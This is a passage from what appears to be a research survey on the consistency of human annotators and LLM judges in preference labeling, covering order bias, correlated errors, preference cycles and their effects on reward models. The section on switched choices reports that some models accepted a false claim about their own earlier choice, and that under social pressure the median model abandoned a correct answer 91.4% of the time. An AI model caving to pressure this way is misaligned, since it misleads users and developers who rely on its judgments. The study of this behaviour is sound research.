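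Duplicates measure only the product η(1 − δ), so they cannot separate carelessness from uncertainty. Ignoring ties, the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a product of 0.36. The participants could have paid attention to 36% of the pairs and answered those consistently, or paid attention to every pair and found 64% of them too close to call. Because the model gives every pair the same δ, an annotator who happens to receive more close pairs will look careless. The company should also reverse some of the duplicates, because repeating pairs in the same order cannot reveal position bias.

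### Switched choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. In 91% of these 200 trials, they did not report the switch.

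People's explanations fitted their original choice in 34.5% of trials and were too vague to fit either answer in 35.5%. People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only 21% of trials. The experiment didn't ask anyone to choose again, so it tests attention and memory more directly than the stability of preferences.

In the other half of the study, 15 models picked an answer, explained their choice, and were then calmly told that they had picked the other answer. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

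The people and the models were tested under different conditions, so the figures of 91% and 1.5% don't show that models know their own preferences better than people do. The models still had both answers and their own explanation, while the people saw a single answer with no label. When Wu had the models first give only a label, without an explanation, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

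Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had picked, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. No human participant faced this pressure, so the study cannot show whether people would have switched less often.

Wu also trained two small reward models on data with a random share of the labels reversed. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for the model with 2 billion. Yet the smaller model's accuracy at picking the chosen answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

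The Bradley–Terry model explains why the gap shrinks much faster than accuracy. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, its score is 1.39 higher. Reversing 30% of labels at random lowers the observed preference to 62% and the lead to 0.49, but the same answer still scores higher. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%, which is worrying because labelers are least consistent on close pairs. When half the labels were reversed at random, they contained no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, although its scores kept rising.

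Wu chose which labels to reverse, so these results show what would happen if labels were wrong at a given rate. They are not evidence that choice blindness causes that error rate, because an ordinary labeling platform records the annotator's original click.

### Errors that more labels can and cannot remove

A group of people may produce better labels than a judge model, even if the judge is more consistent than any one of them. Suppose five annotators each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If a judge is right 80% of the time and repeats the same mistakes on every call, the majority vote of five calls is also right 80% of the time.

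People's mistakes have many causes, such as fatigue, memories of earlier answers, and standards that change from day to day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which phrases in research papers annoyed them. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of one group of recent phrases annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Some changes may be improvements, because annotators learn as they work.

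In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each one, then repeated the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels, in a pattern that repeated model runs did not show. Shvets suggests using this variation to detect annotators who secretly rely on a model, but with only one reader, this is more a hypothesis than a test.

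How much extra labels help depends on the average correlation ρ between their errors. A set of n labels is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, all n labels count, but if ρ is above 0, the value cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many labels the developer collects.

For repeated calls to one judge, ρ can be close to 1. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. It found ρ between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five calls to a Qwen3 judge are therefore equivalent to at most 1.05 independent calls, and five calls to a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 or 1.4.

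Using different models as judges helps, but a panel of them is worth fewer independent judges than it contains. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by running five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

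Stronger judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. They come from different companies, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to 1.4 judges with independent errors.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of that correlation, because when the key is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to err. If 3% of the key were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of pairs, measured accuracy would be about 92% and the correlation would already be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested random mistakes in the key, but only for the ten weaker judges, whose own frequent errors make such mistakes less noticeable.

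People also share biases. The annotators in PluriHarms scored one wording of the reactor request 15 points higher on average than the other, and averaging over more annotators would not remove that difference. People still plausibly have an advantage over judge models, because a developer can hire annotators with different backgrounds, while every call to a judge uses the same trained network. None of these studies measured ρ for people and models on the same pairs, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

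### A matched protocol

A fair comparison has to give people and models the same task and compare each labeler with itself. It can follow the shared protocol for all the axiom tests, with these additions:

1. Use the same pairs and instructions for everyone.
2. Have each labeler judge every assigned pair twice. Choose half of the pairs at random to return in the same order and half to return reversed, to separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of order.
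3. Leave several days and many other pairs between a person's two verdicts, and hide the first one. Memory makes people look too consistent after a short gap, and real changes of mind make them look less consistent after a long one, so testing two different gaps is better still.
4. Offer everyone the same tie option, and count reversals separately from changes between a tie and a win.
5. Split the results into close and distant pairs, and report disagreement between people as a separate figure.

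How ties are counted can alone decide the result. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people gave exactly the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 82%. But the people preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons and the two models in 6.7%, a gap well within the margin of error. In most of the people's disagreements, one person called a tie and the other didn't.

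Such a study is feasible but would take about 300 hours of annotator time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 25% rate of changed verdicts for people and a 15% rate for a model, it needs about 250 repeated pairs from each. Testing two levels of closeness and two kinds of repeat brings the human total to 1,000 repeated pairs, or 2,000 verdicts. In a timing test for SAGE, people took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy comparison and 10.4 minutes per hard one. At that pace, 20 annotators would need about 15 hours each.

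## What passing or failing the tests shows about validity

A labeler whose choices are consistent can still be systematically wrong. For example, a judge model that always prefers the longer answer passes all the axiom tests, but it would choose a rambling wrong answer over a short correct one.

Figures in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show that the better answer is the longer one in 40.3% of pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. This judge would therefore do worse than random guessing. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would pass the same axiom tests and be right 59.7% of the time.

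The problem extends beyond length. If all of a labeler's pairwise verdicts are reversed, its flip rate and number of circular triads stay the same, but an accuracy of 80% becomes 20%. A test that checks only whether pairwise verdicts are consistent with each other would therefore give the original and reversed labelers the same result.

Recent judges are not this crude. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges (0.010 at most), although they used only one prompt. But some coherent judges do have poor standards. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports on two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen to 92.3%. The models scored each answer on its own,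 so a ranking based on one round of scores cannot contain an order effect or a cycle. Yet LLaMA's scores correlated only 0.275 with the average ratings of nine people, and Qwen's only 0.340, while the people's own ratings correlated 0.967 with each other. Both judges are old, and a version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current judges.

### Verdicts that ought to change

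Order symmetry and IIA specify changes that should leave a preference alone. Neither specifies a change that should reverse it. Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of response:

- *Invariance* (S) is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- *Construct sensitivity* (R) is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge that approved every text would score 1 on S and 0 on R, while one that changed its verdict after any edit would score 0 on S and 1 on R. The paper proves that any combination of the two scores is possible, so one cannot infer R from a high S.

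The judges in the experiment assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A relevant edit might extend a finding about one river basin to all basins or delete the word "may", while an irrelevant edit might reorder the clauses or change the formatting. Three annotators decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more, and the researchers kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. On average, the seven judges scored 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R, which means they missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts.

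S is high partly because of the design. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose each judge's cutoff for turning scores into verdicts so that S would be at least 0.90. A looser cutoff would have raised R and lowered S. The researchers also dropped the edits that padded a sentence, because the annotators disagreed about whether padding changes its meaning. S therefore does not show whether the judges ignore length.

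R varied widely between judges, from 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. When asked to grade the same text again, Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more of the scale, which makes exact repeats less likely. Still, a tester who chose between these two on repeatability alone would pick Llama 4 Scout, which missed nine in ten relevant changes.

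### Failures on close and distant pairs

A judge that fails a consistency test may still rank answers well. Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the importance of a flip depends on how far apart the two answers are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the score gap:

log P(A beats B) − log P(B beats A) = r(A) − r(B)

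If A leads B by 0.1, two independent verdicts disagree about half the time, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1. If A leads by 3, they disagree only 9% of the time, but a reversal changes it by 3. Annotators who change their minds about close pairs after a few days may therefore do little harm to the final ranking, but an ordinary flip rate counts all reversals equally.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The judges that disagreed mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

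They then tested six small models as judges on two collections of 200 texts each. One contained school reading passages that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and the other contained graded student essays. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders, and the researchers correlated its final ranking with the human one. This gave 12 correlations, one for each judge on each collection.

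| Measure of consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after a swap, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Same verdict after a swap, closest quarter of pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Same verdict after a swap, most distant quarter | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Share of triples that violate transitivity | −0.608 | 0.174 |

The overall rate can be misleading. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on nearly all the others it picked whichever text came first. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78%. Yet the two models' rankings were about equally good, correlating with the teachers' ranking at 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

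The study is too small to show that overall consistency is uninformative. With 12 data points, an observed correlation of 0.559 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.86. The correlation with overall consistency also differs between the two collections. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.37 for the reading passages and 0.83 for the essays, though each figure is based on only six judges. All the texts are educational, and none of the judges is a frontier model.

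The measure that best predicts validity also requires an answer key, because Brocai and Becker used human ratings to decide which pairs were distant. A tester can't replace those ratings with the judge's own scores. The length-only judge would be perfectly consistent on the pairs its own scores marked as distant, because those would be the pairs with the largest differences in length.

### Does consistency track accuracy?

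*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* presents opposing evidence. It compared its 13 judges' two SAGE scores with their error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on 599 SAGE questions with known answers from RewardBench 2.

| SAGE score | Correlation with LLMBar errors | Correlation with RewardBench 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pair instability | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| Total-order violation | 0.791 | 0.879 |

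The two rows provide nearly the same evidence, because total-order violation mostly measures pair instability again. Even so, the correlations are high, and the less consistent judges made more mistakes.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the verdicts of eight small judges and gave each judge a reliability weight, without human labels. Judges whose probabilities respond more sharply to differences in score get more weight. When the judges compared summaries, the weights correlated 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human rankings. For replies in conversations, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67. Because all the judges share one set of scores, a judge also gets more weight for agreeing with the rest of the panel.

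These findings conflict with Brocai and Becker's less than they seem to. The range of 0 to 0.86 includes SAGE's correlations with LLMBar. SAGE's judges also range from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a weak model is likely to be both noisy and wrong. Differences in general ability could therefore produce a high correlation even if consistency is a poor guide to which of two similarly able judges is more accurate.

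Such a correlation also holds only for the judges in the sample. If they all make an honest but imperfect attempt at the task, noise is a major source of error, and inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Adding the length-only judge would weaken the correlation, because none of its errors come from noise. Qian and colleagues concede that if most judges on a panel consistently prefer longer answers, their method cannot distinguish that majority from a correct one.

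The benchmarks have weaknesses too, because agreement with their labels partly measures agreement about style. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length and formatting. These predictors picked the preferred answer in 62.4% of RewardBench 2 pairs and matched 67.4% of human votes on MT-Bench.

### How much error a contradiction proves

SAGE's researchers also argue that incoherence sets a minimum error rate. Suppose the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. To correct all of a judge's mistakes, one would have to change every wrong verdict, and the result would be a consistent ranking. Total-order violation is the *smallest* number of changes that produces any consistent ranking, so

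number of errors ≥ total-order violation

On SAGE's hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.079 violations in 30 verdicts per question, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum is 29.6%. SAGE's correlations don't test these minimums, because they compare rankings of the judges, not numbers of errors.

The same reasoning applies to a single pair. When one answer is better, every flip contains at least one wrong verdict, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate. Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, show how far the actual error rate can exceed that minimum.

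| Judge | Flip rate | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 8% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 13% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 37% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 19% | 32% |

The flip rates and error rates come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate. Judges that flip more tend to make more errors, as SAGE's correlations suggest. But for Llama 3.3 70B, about 21 of the 34 points are errors that swapping the order would not reveal, because the judge made the same mistake both times.

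A judge with few violations can still make many errors. One that exactly reverses the correct ranking has no violations and gets every verdict wrong. With forced choices, a contradiction guarantees some correct verdicts as well as some errors. If three answers have a true order, a circular triad contains one or two errors, while a transitive triple can contain anything from zero to three.

The bound also depends on the assumption that the correct verdicts form one ranking. This assumption is reasonable for a mathematical question with one right answer but open to dispute for the goldfish poems.

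### Money pumps and incomparable answers

In the money pump, the classic argument for transitivity, someone with circular preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up with what they started with. A developer who replaces a draft answer whenever a labeler prefers a rewrite can run into the same problem. If the labeler's preferences are circular, the developer can pay for three rewrites and end up with the first draft.

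One reply is that a person who foresees the whole series of trades can refuse to start. The argument would then show only that acting on circular preferences without looking ahead loses money, not that the preferences are irrational. A judge model that sees each pair in a fresh context cannot look ahead, so this reply does little to defend it.

A deeper objection is that the labeler may have no preference to begin with. Suppose a patient asks about a diagnosis and gets two answers, one kind and the other blunt but more precise. A labeler may value both kindness and precision but have no way to weigh one against the other. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. If the two answers were equal in value, correcting a typo in the blunt one would make it better than the kind one. If the labeler still cannot say which is better after the correction, the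 answers are *incomparable* for that labeler.

Forced choices can then create a cycle without any circular preferences. The labeler prefers the corrected blunt answer to the one with the typo. When forced to choose, the labeler might also pick the kind answer over the corrected one, and the one with the typo over the kind one. These three choices form a circular triad, although the labeler had a preference in only one of the pairs. If the labeler decides the other two by coin toss, this happens a quarter of the time. None of the choices is an error, so the minimum error rate calculated above would be wrong here.

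Defenders of transitivity and completeness can reply that this labeler is also open to a form of money pump. If the labeler swaps the corrected answer for the kind one, and then the kind one for the one with the typo, they end up with an answer strictly worse than the one they started with. A person can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse, but a judge that gets a fresh context for each pair can't remember its earlier choices.

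Experiments on people support the idea that forcing a choice creates some of the inconsistency. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had one group choose between real goods and let another pay a small cost to defer the choice. According to their supplement, 56% of the 130 people who had to choose never violated the weak axiom, compared with 72% of the 215 who could defer. People who defer make fewer choices that could conflict, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers also found that a model with incomplete preferences explained the second group's behavior, including the deferrals, better than the standard rational model. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) addresses the related problem of distinguishing incomplete preferences from indifference, which an ordinary tie button cannot do.

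Incomparability can excuse unstable verdicts and some cycles, including those from a labeler who switches between several rankings. It cannot excuse choosing an answer that is worse on every criterion, or a systematic preference for the answer shown first, since position is not a reason to value an answer. A tester can check whether the excuse applies by asking about one criterion at a time. Conflict between criteria is a plausible explanation if the labeler's choices are transitive on kindness and on precision separately but not overall. It is not a plausible explanation for a cycle in judgments of precision alone.

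Tests against human labels have the same problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when an item has several defensible ratings, the common practice of reducing them to one "gold" label can change which judge a developer selects. A judge that disagrees with that label may have given another of the defensible ratings.

### Diagnosing a result

Checking whether other judges fail in the same way can help identify the cause of a failure. Gupta and Kumar found that when four models assessed summaries, reliability depended more on the criterion than on the judge. All four were reliable on coherence and relevance, but none was reliable on fluency or factual consistency. Replacing the judge is unlikely to fix a failure that all the judges share.

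The table lists the most likely causes of each pattern and a check that would help to separate them.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change when the same pair returns in the same order | Carelessness, random sampling or a close pair | Compare the rates for close and distant pairs, using outside ratings to sort them |
| Repeats agree, but swaps cause flips towards one place | Position bias | Estimate the order term on this task, then show every pair in both orders |
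| Verdicts flip on pairs that others consider far apart | The judge misses the difference or applies another standard | Have an expert read a sample of these pairs |
| Circular triads disappear when repeats are combined by majority vote | Occasional slips | Collect more repeats on the affected pairs |
| Circular triads persist among verdicts that survive a swap | Several criteria, incomparable answers or truly circular preferences | Ask about each criterion separately and offer a "cannot compare" option |
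| Pooled labels form a cycle, but individuals do not | Annotators with different rankings | Analyze the annotators separately and look for groups |
| A near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles | Reasonable substitution | Compare choices within each prompt before calling it a defect |
| An unrelated or clearly worse answer changes the preference between two others | A menu effect, or new information from the added answer, as in Sen's objection | Add an option that contains no new information |
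| Scores favor one answer and direct choices favor the other | The two formats give a feature such as length different weight | Vary that feature and keep the content fixed |
| Several judges fail on the same criterion | A vague criterion or no single right answer | Rewrite the criterion and measure agreement among people |
| No violations | A valid judge, or one that consistently applies the wrong rule | Make edits that should reverse the verdict, and compare the judge with a rule based only on length |

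## What violations do to a learned reward

Inconsistent labels damage a reward model in different ways, depending on which axiom the labeler broke. Order bias shrinks the gaps between scores, cycles can erase those gaps, and near-copies among the answers offered can give the less popular answer the highest score.

### Order bias shrinks the gaps

Suppose a judge rates answer X one point above answer Y on its own scale, and its order term adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first. If X always comes first, the judge picks it 95% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model learns that X is better by 3 points. If X always comes second, the judge picks it only 27% of the time, and the model learns that Y is better by 1 point.

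Randomizing the positions removes this tilt. X then wins 61% of the time on average, which corresponds to a learned gap of 0.45. The model ranks the pair correctly, but the gap it learns is less than half the true gap.

A developer can instead show every pair in both orders and discard the pairs that flip. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that X wins both comparisons rather than Y are

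exp(gap + order term) × exp(gap − order term) = exp(2 × gap)

The order term cancels, and the model learns exactly twice the true gap. The table compares the two methods for an order term of 2.

| True gap | Learned gap, random order | Learned gap, flips discarded | Pairs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.74 | 8 | 88% |

Doubling every gap does little harm, because the developer can rescale the scores. Random order is harder to correct, because it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Discarding labels that flip when the order is reversed wastes most of the labels on close pairs. It fails for a judge at temperature zero, which always follows the order when the order term exceeds the gap, so the method discards every close pair.

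In the last step of training, the size of the reward gap between X and Y affects how much the model changes. In the standard method, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of X over Y by exp(gap/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a gap of 0.45 multiplies them by only 2.5. A lower β could compensate if order bias were the same on every task, but GPT-4o-mini's order effect changes direction between tasks. Training would then change the model more on tasks where the judge has less order bias, whether or not those tasks matter more.

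Smaller gaps also take more data to learn. By the usual approximation, detecting that X is better takes about 34 labels without order bias and 157 with an order term of 2. With the order term of 4.7 that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed on summaries, the learned gap would be 0.04, and detecting it would take about 18,000 labels.

### Cycles flatten the scores

Suppose a labeler picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one answer and 30% with the other, or half overall. All three therefore get the same score, and the model predicts that each answer in a pair will win 50% of the time.

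The average loss per comparison is then 0.693. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would reach 0.611. A labeler who flipped coins would also produce equal scores and a loss of 0.693, so the developer cannot tell from the training results whether the labeler has circular preferences or no preferences at all.

Equal scores are a defensible response to a real cycle, and they leave the chatbot's starting odds among the three answers unchanged. The result is worse when some comparisons are missing. If the developer never collects C against A, the reward model scores A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, so it predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although the labeler would pick C 70% of the time. If the developer collects that comparison half as often as the others, the model still predicts that A wins 60% of the time. When preferences are circular, the developer's choice of which pairs to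 label can therefore determine which answer gets the highest reward.

### How a longer menu reverses the reward

*RLHF and IIA* reports an experiment in which changing the menu of answers reversed the learned reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be short and GPT-4's more informative. GPT-4 also played the annotators. It was instructed to pick a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in 70%, and it picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time overall.

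The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Each query in the second offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained a small reward model on each set and tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher, and it predicted about 70% of the simulated choices. The one trained on menus of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

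The simulated annotators' preferences had not changed. On a menu of four, the short answer still gets 30% of the choices, but the three informative answers split the other 70% and get about 23% each. Under Luce's rule, an answer chosen more often than another on the same menu must have a higher score, so the short answer scores higher than each informative one by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. On a menu of two, it scores lower than the informative one by ln(70/30), or 0.85. Two informative answers would not have reversed the result, because each would still get 35%.

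The paper also proves a general version for people who like one kind of answer and don't care which example of it they get. Suppose 60% of them like the first kind, and the chatbot that fills the menus writes that kind 80% of the time. On menus of four that contain both kinds, the first kind takes up 66% of the places on average but gets only 60% of the choices, so the reward model scores it lower than the second. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the answers that fewer people want, and DPO fails in the same way. This becomes more likely the better the chatbot already is at writing popular answers.

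Comparisons between pairs of answers mostly avoid this problem. When a pair has one answer of each kind, each kind fills exactly half of the places, so any majority is enough to win. The exceptions are training methods that use the probability of an exact text as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has ten possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has a hundred. Such a method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the chatbot expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time (15 parts to 100). The paper suggests that this would favor long answers, which can be worded in more ways.

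The paper tentatively proposes a remedy, which is to convert each choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices. Pairing the chosen answer with every rejected one doesn't help in this example. For every 100 queries, the short answer is chosen 30 times and beats three informative answers each time, for 90 pairwise wins. An informative answer is chosen the other 70 times and beats the short one each time, for 70 pairwise wins. The learned gap is ln(90/70), again 0.25 in favor of the short answer.

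Asking for a full ranking solves the problem. An annotator who wants information then ranks all three informative answers above the short one, and the short answer wins only 30% of its pairs. OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers for an early chatbot and split them into pairs, according to its 2022 account, quoted in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real reward model, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. It reports one question in detail, with simulated annotators and menus built from near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found much weaker substitution when judges compared different chatbots' answers to the same prompt. The risk is greatest for developers who draw several answers from one chatbot and ask only which is best.

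### Filtering contradictory labels

If contradictions come from careless labeling, deleting them should help. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the training data for a judge model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 chatbots in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. They then looked for groups of answers connected by loops of preferences. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and kept only the labels that agreed with that ranking, about 80% of the data.

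A small judge trained on the filtered labels was more coherent. On answers from seven other chatbots, the share of answers in a loop fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth of the labels had little effect, so the improvement came from removing those particular labels. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four of the roughly 650 test questions.

The loop rates are high partly because ties can create a loop, as when A beats B and both tie with C. Many of the removed labels may therefore reflect order bias or close pairs. The method also assumes that the answer with more wins in a loop is better. If the loop comes from two conflicting criteria, filtering deletes the evidence of the conflict.

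A scalar reward model would probably gain less from the filter than the pairwise judge that Yu and colleagues trained. For a perfect three-way cycle, the filter ranks all three answers as equal and drops every label. A Bradley–Terry model would have given them equal scores anyway, provided each comparison appeared equally often.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered preference labels by agreement with a trusted source instead. They collected 40 million preference pairs and had people verify a small set using search engines and other tools. They then used reward models and judge models, guided by that set, to select which other labels to keep. On the remaining 26 million pairs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had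 70 billion parameters.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from checking the labels against facts and clear guidelines. In one round of curation, filtering by judge models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the model by 0.4 points, and people who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2.

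The team also reversed the discarded labels and added them to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. The filter discards labels that its trusted models reject, so a reversed label is mostly those models' own opinion. The gain shows that this opinion is useful, but it doesn't prove that the original labelers were systematically wrong. Filtering this way assumes that disagreement with the trusted models is error. That is reasonable for code and arithmetic, but on matters of taste it could remove a legitimate minority view. Dropping inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk, since in PluriHarms it also made the harm labels stricter.

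### Reward models that can represent a cycle

Another response is to keep the contradictory labels and change the model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the general preference model, which gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of one score. In the simplest version, the vector is an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds of A over B are the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats every answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own.

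Three arrows of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time. This model can therefore reach a loss of 0.611, which a Bradley–Terry model cannot reach. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of the sine, so order symmetry still holds. The model also reads each answer only once, whereas a judge must read every pair.

The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences in artificial cycles, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A Bradley–Terry model could have achieved at most 67%, because no ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. This confirms that the new model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data contain enough of them to matter.

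The other results do not settle that. On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6 to 91.9 for an 8-billion-parameter one. But RewardBench scores separate pairs of answers, and a cycle needs three answers, so something other than cycles probably explains the gain. Chatbots trained with the general preference model had higher win rates against GPT-4-Turbo than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, but lower win rates in 10 of the 12 after a correction for length. They wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969.

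*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a structural problem. The flat version cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three answers in a cycle. The fourth arrow would need the other three within half a turn on one side, but the arrows of a cycle surround the center. More dimensions help with some cycles, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room for a clear winner.

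Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector, so the log-odds are a score gap plus a cyclic part, as in Singh and Davidov's model. A high enough score can now rank an answer above every answer in a cycle, and setting the cyclic part to zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beat the better of the two older models by 1.23 points with a small base model and by 0.85 with a larger one. Those gains are close to the effect of minor design choices, such as removing a constraint on the length of the vectors, which changed the average by between −0.97 and +0.58 points. With the larger base model, the general preference model had no advantage over Bradley–Terry.

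Both vector models treat cycles in the labels as preferences worth learning. If a cycle comes from labeling mistakes or from showing pairs in only one order, a more expressive model will reproduce the error more accurately. Skywork's results are a reason to fix the labels first, although benchmarks with known correct answers can't show any benefit from representing cycles.

### A policy that no rival beats on average

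Even a perfect model of circular preferences doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and the labeler's preference decides the winner. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any rival.

For the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Any single answer would lose 70% of its comparisons with one of the others, but the mixture wins half of its comparisons with each of them.

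Nash learning can produce a very different policy from maximizing a learned reward. Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A highest because of its large win over B, so a policy that maximized reward would always give A. Nash learning gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, Nash learning always gives that answer.

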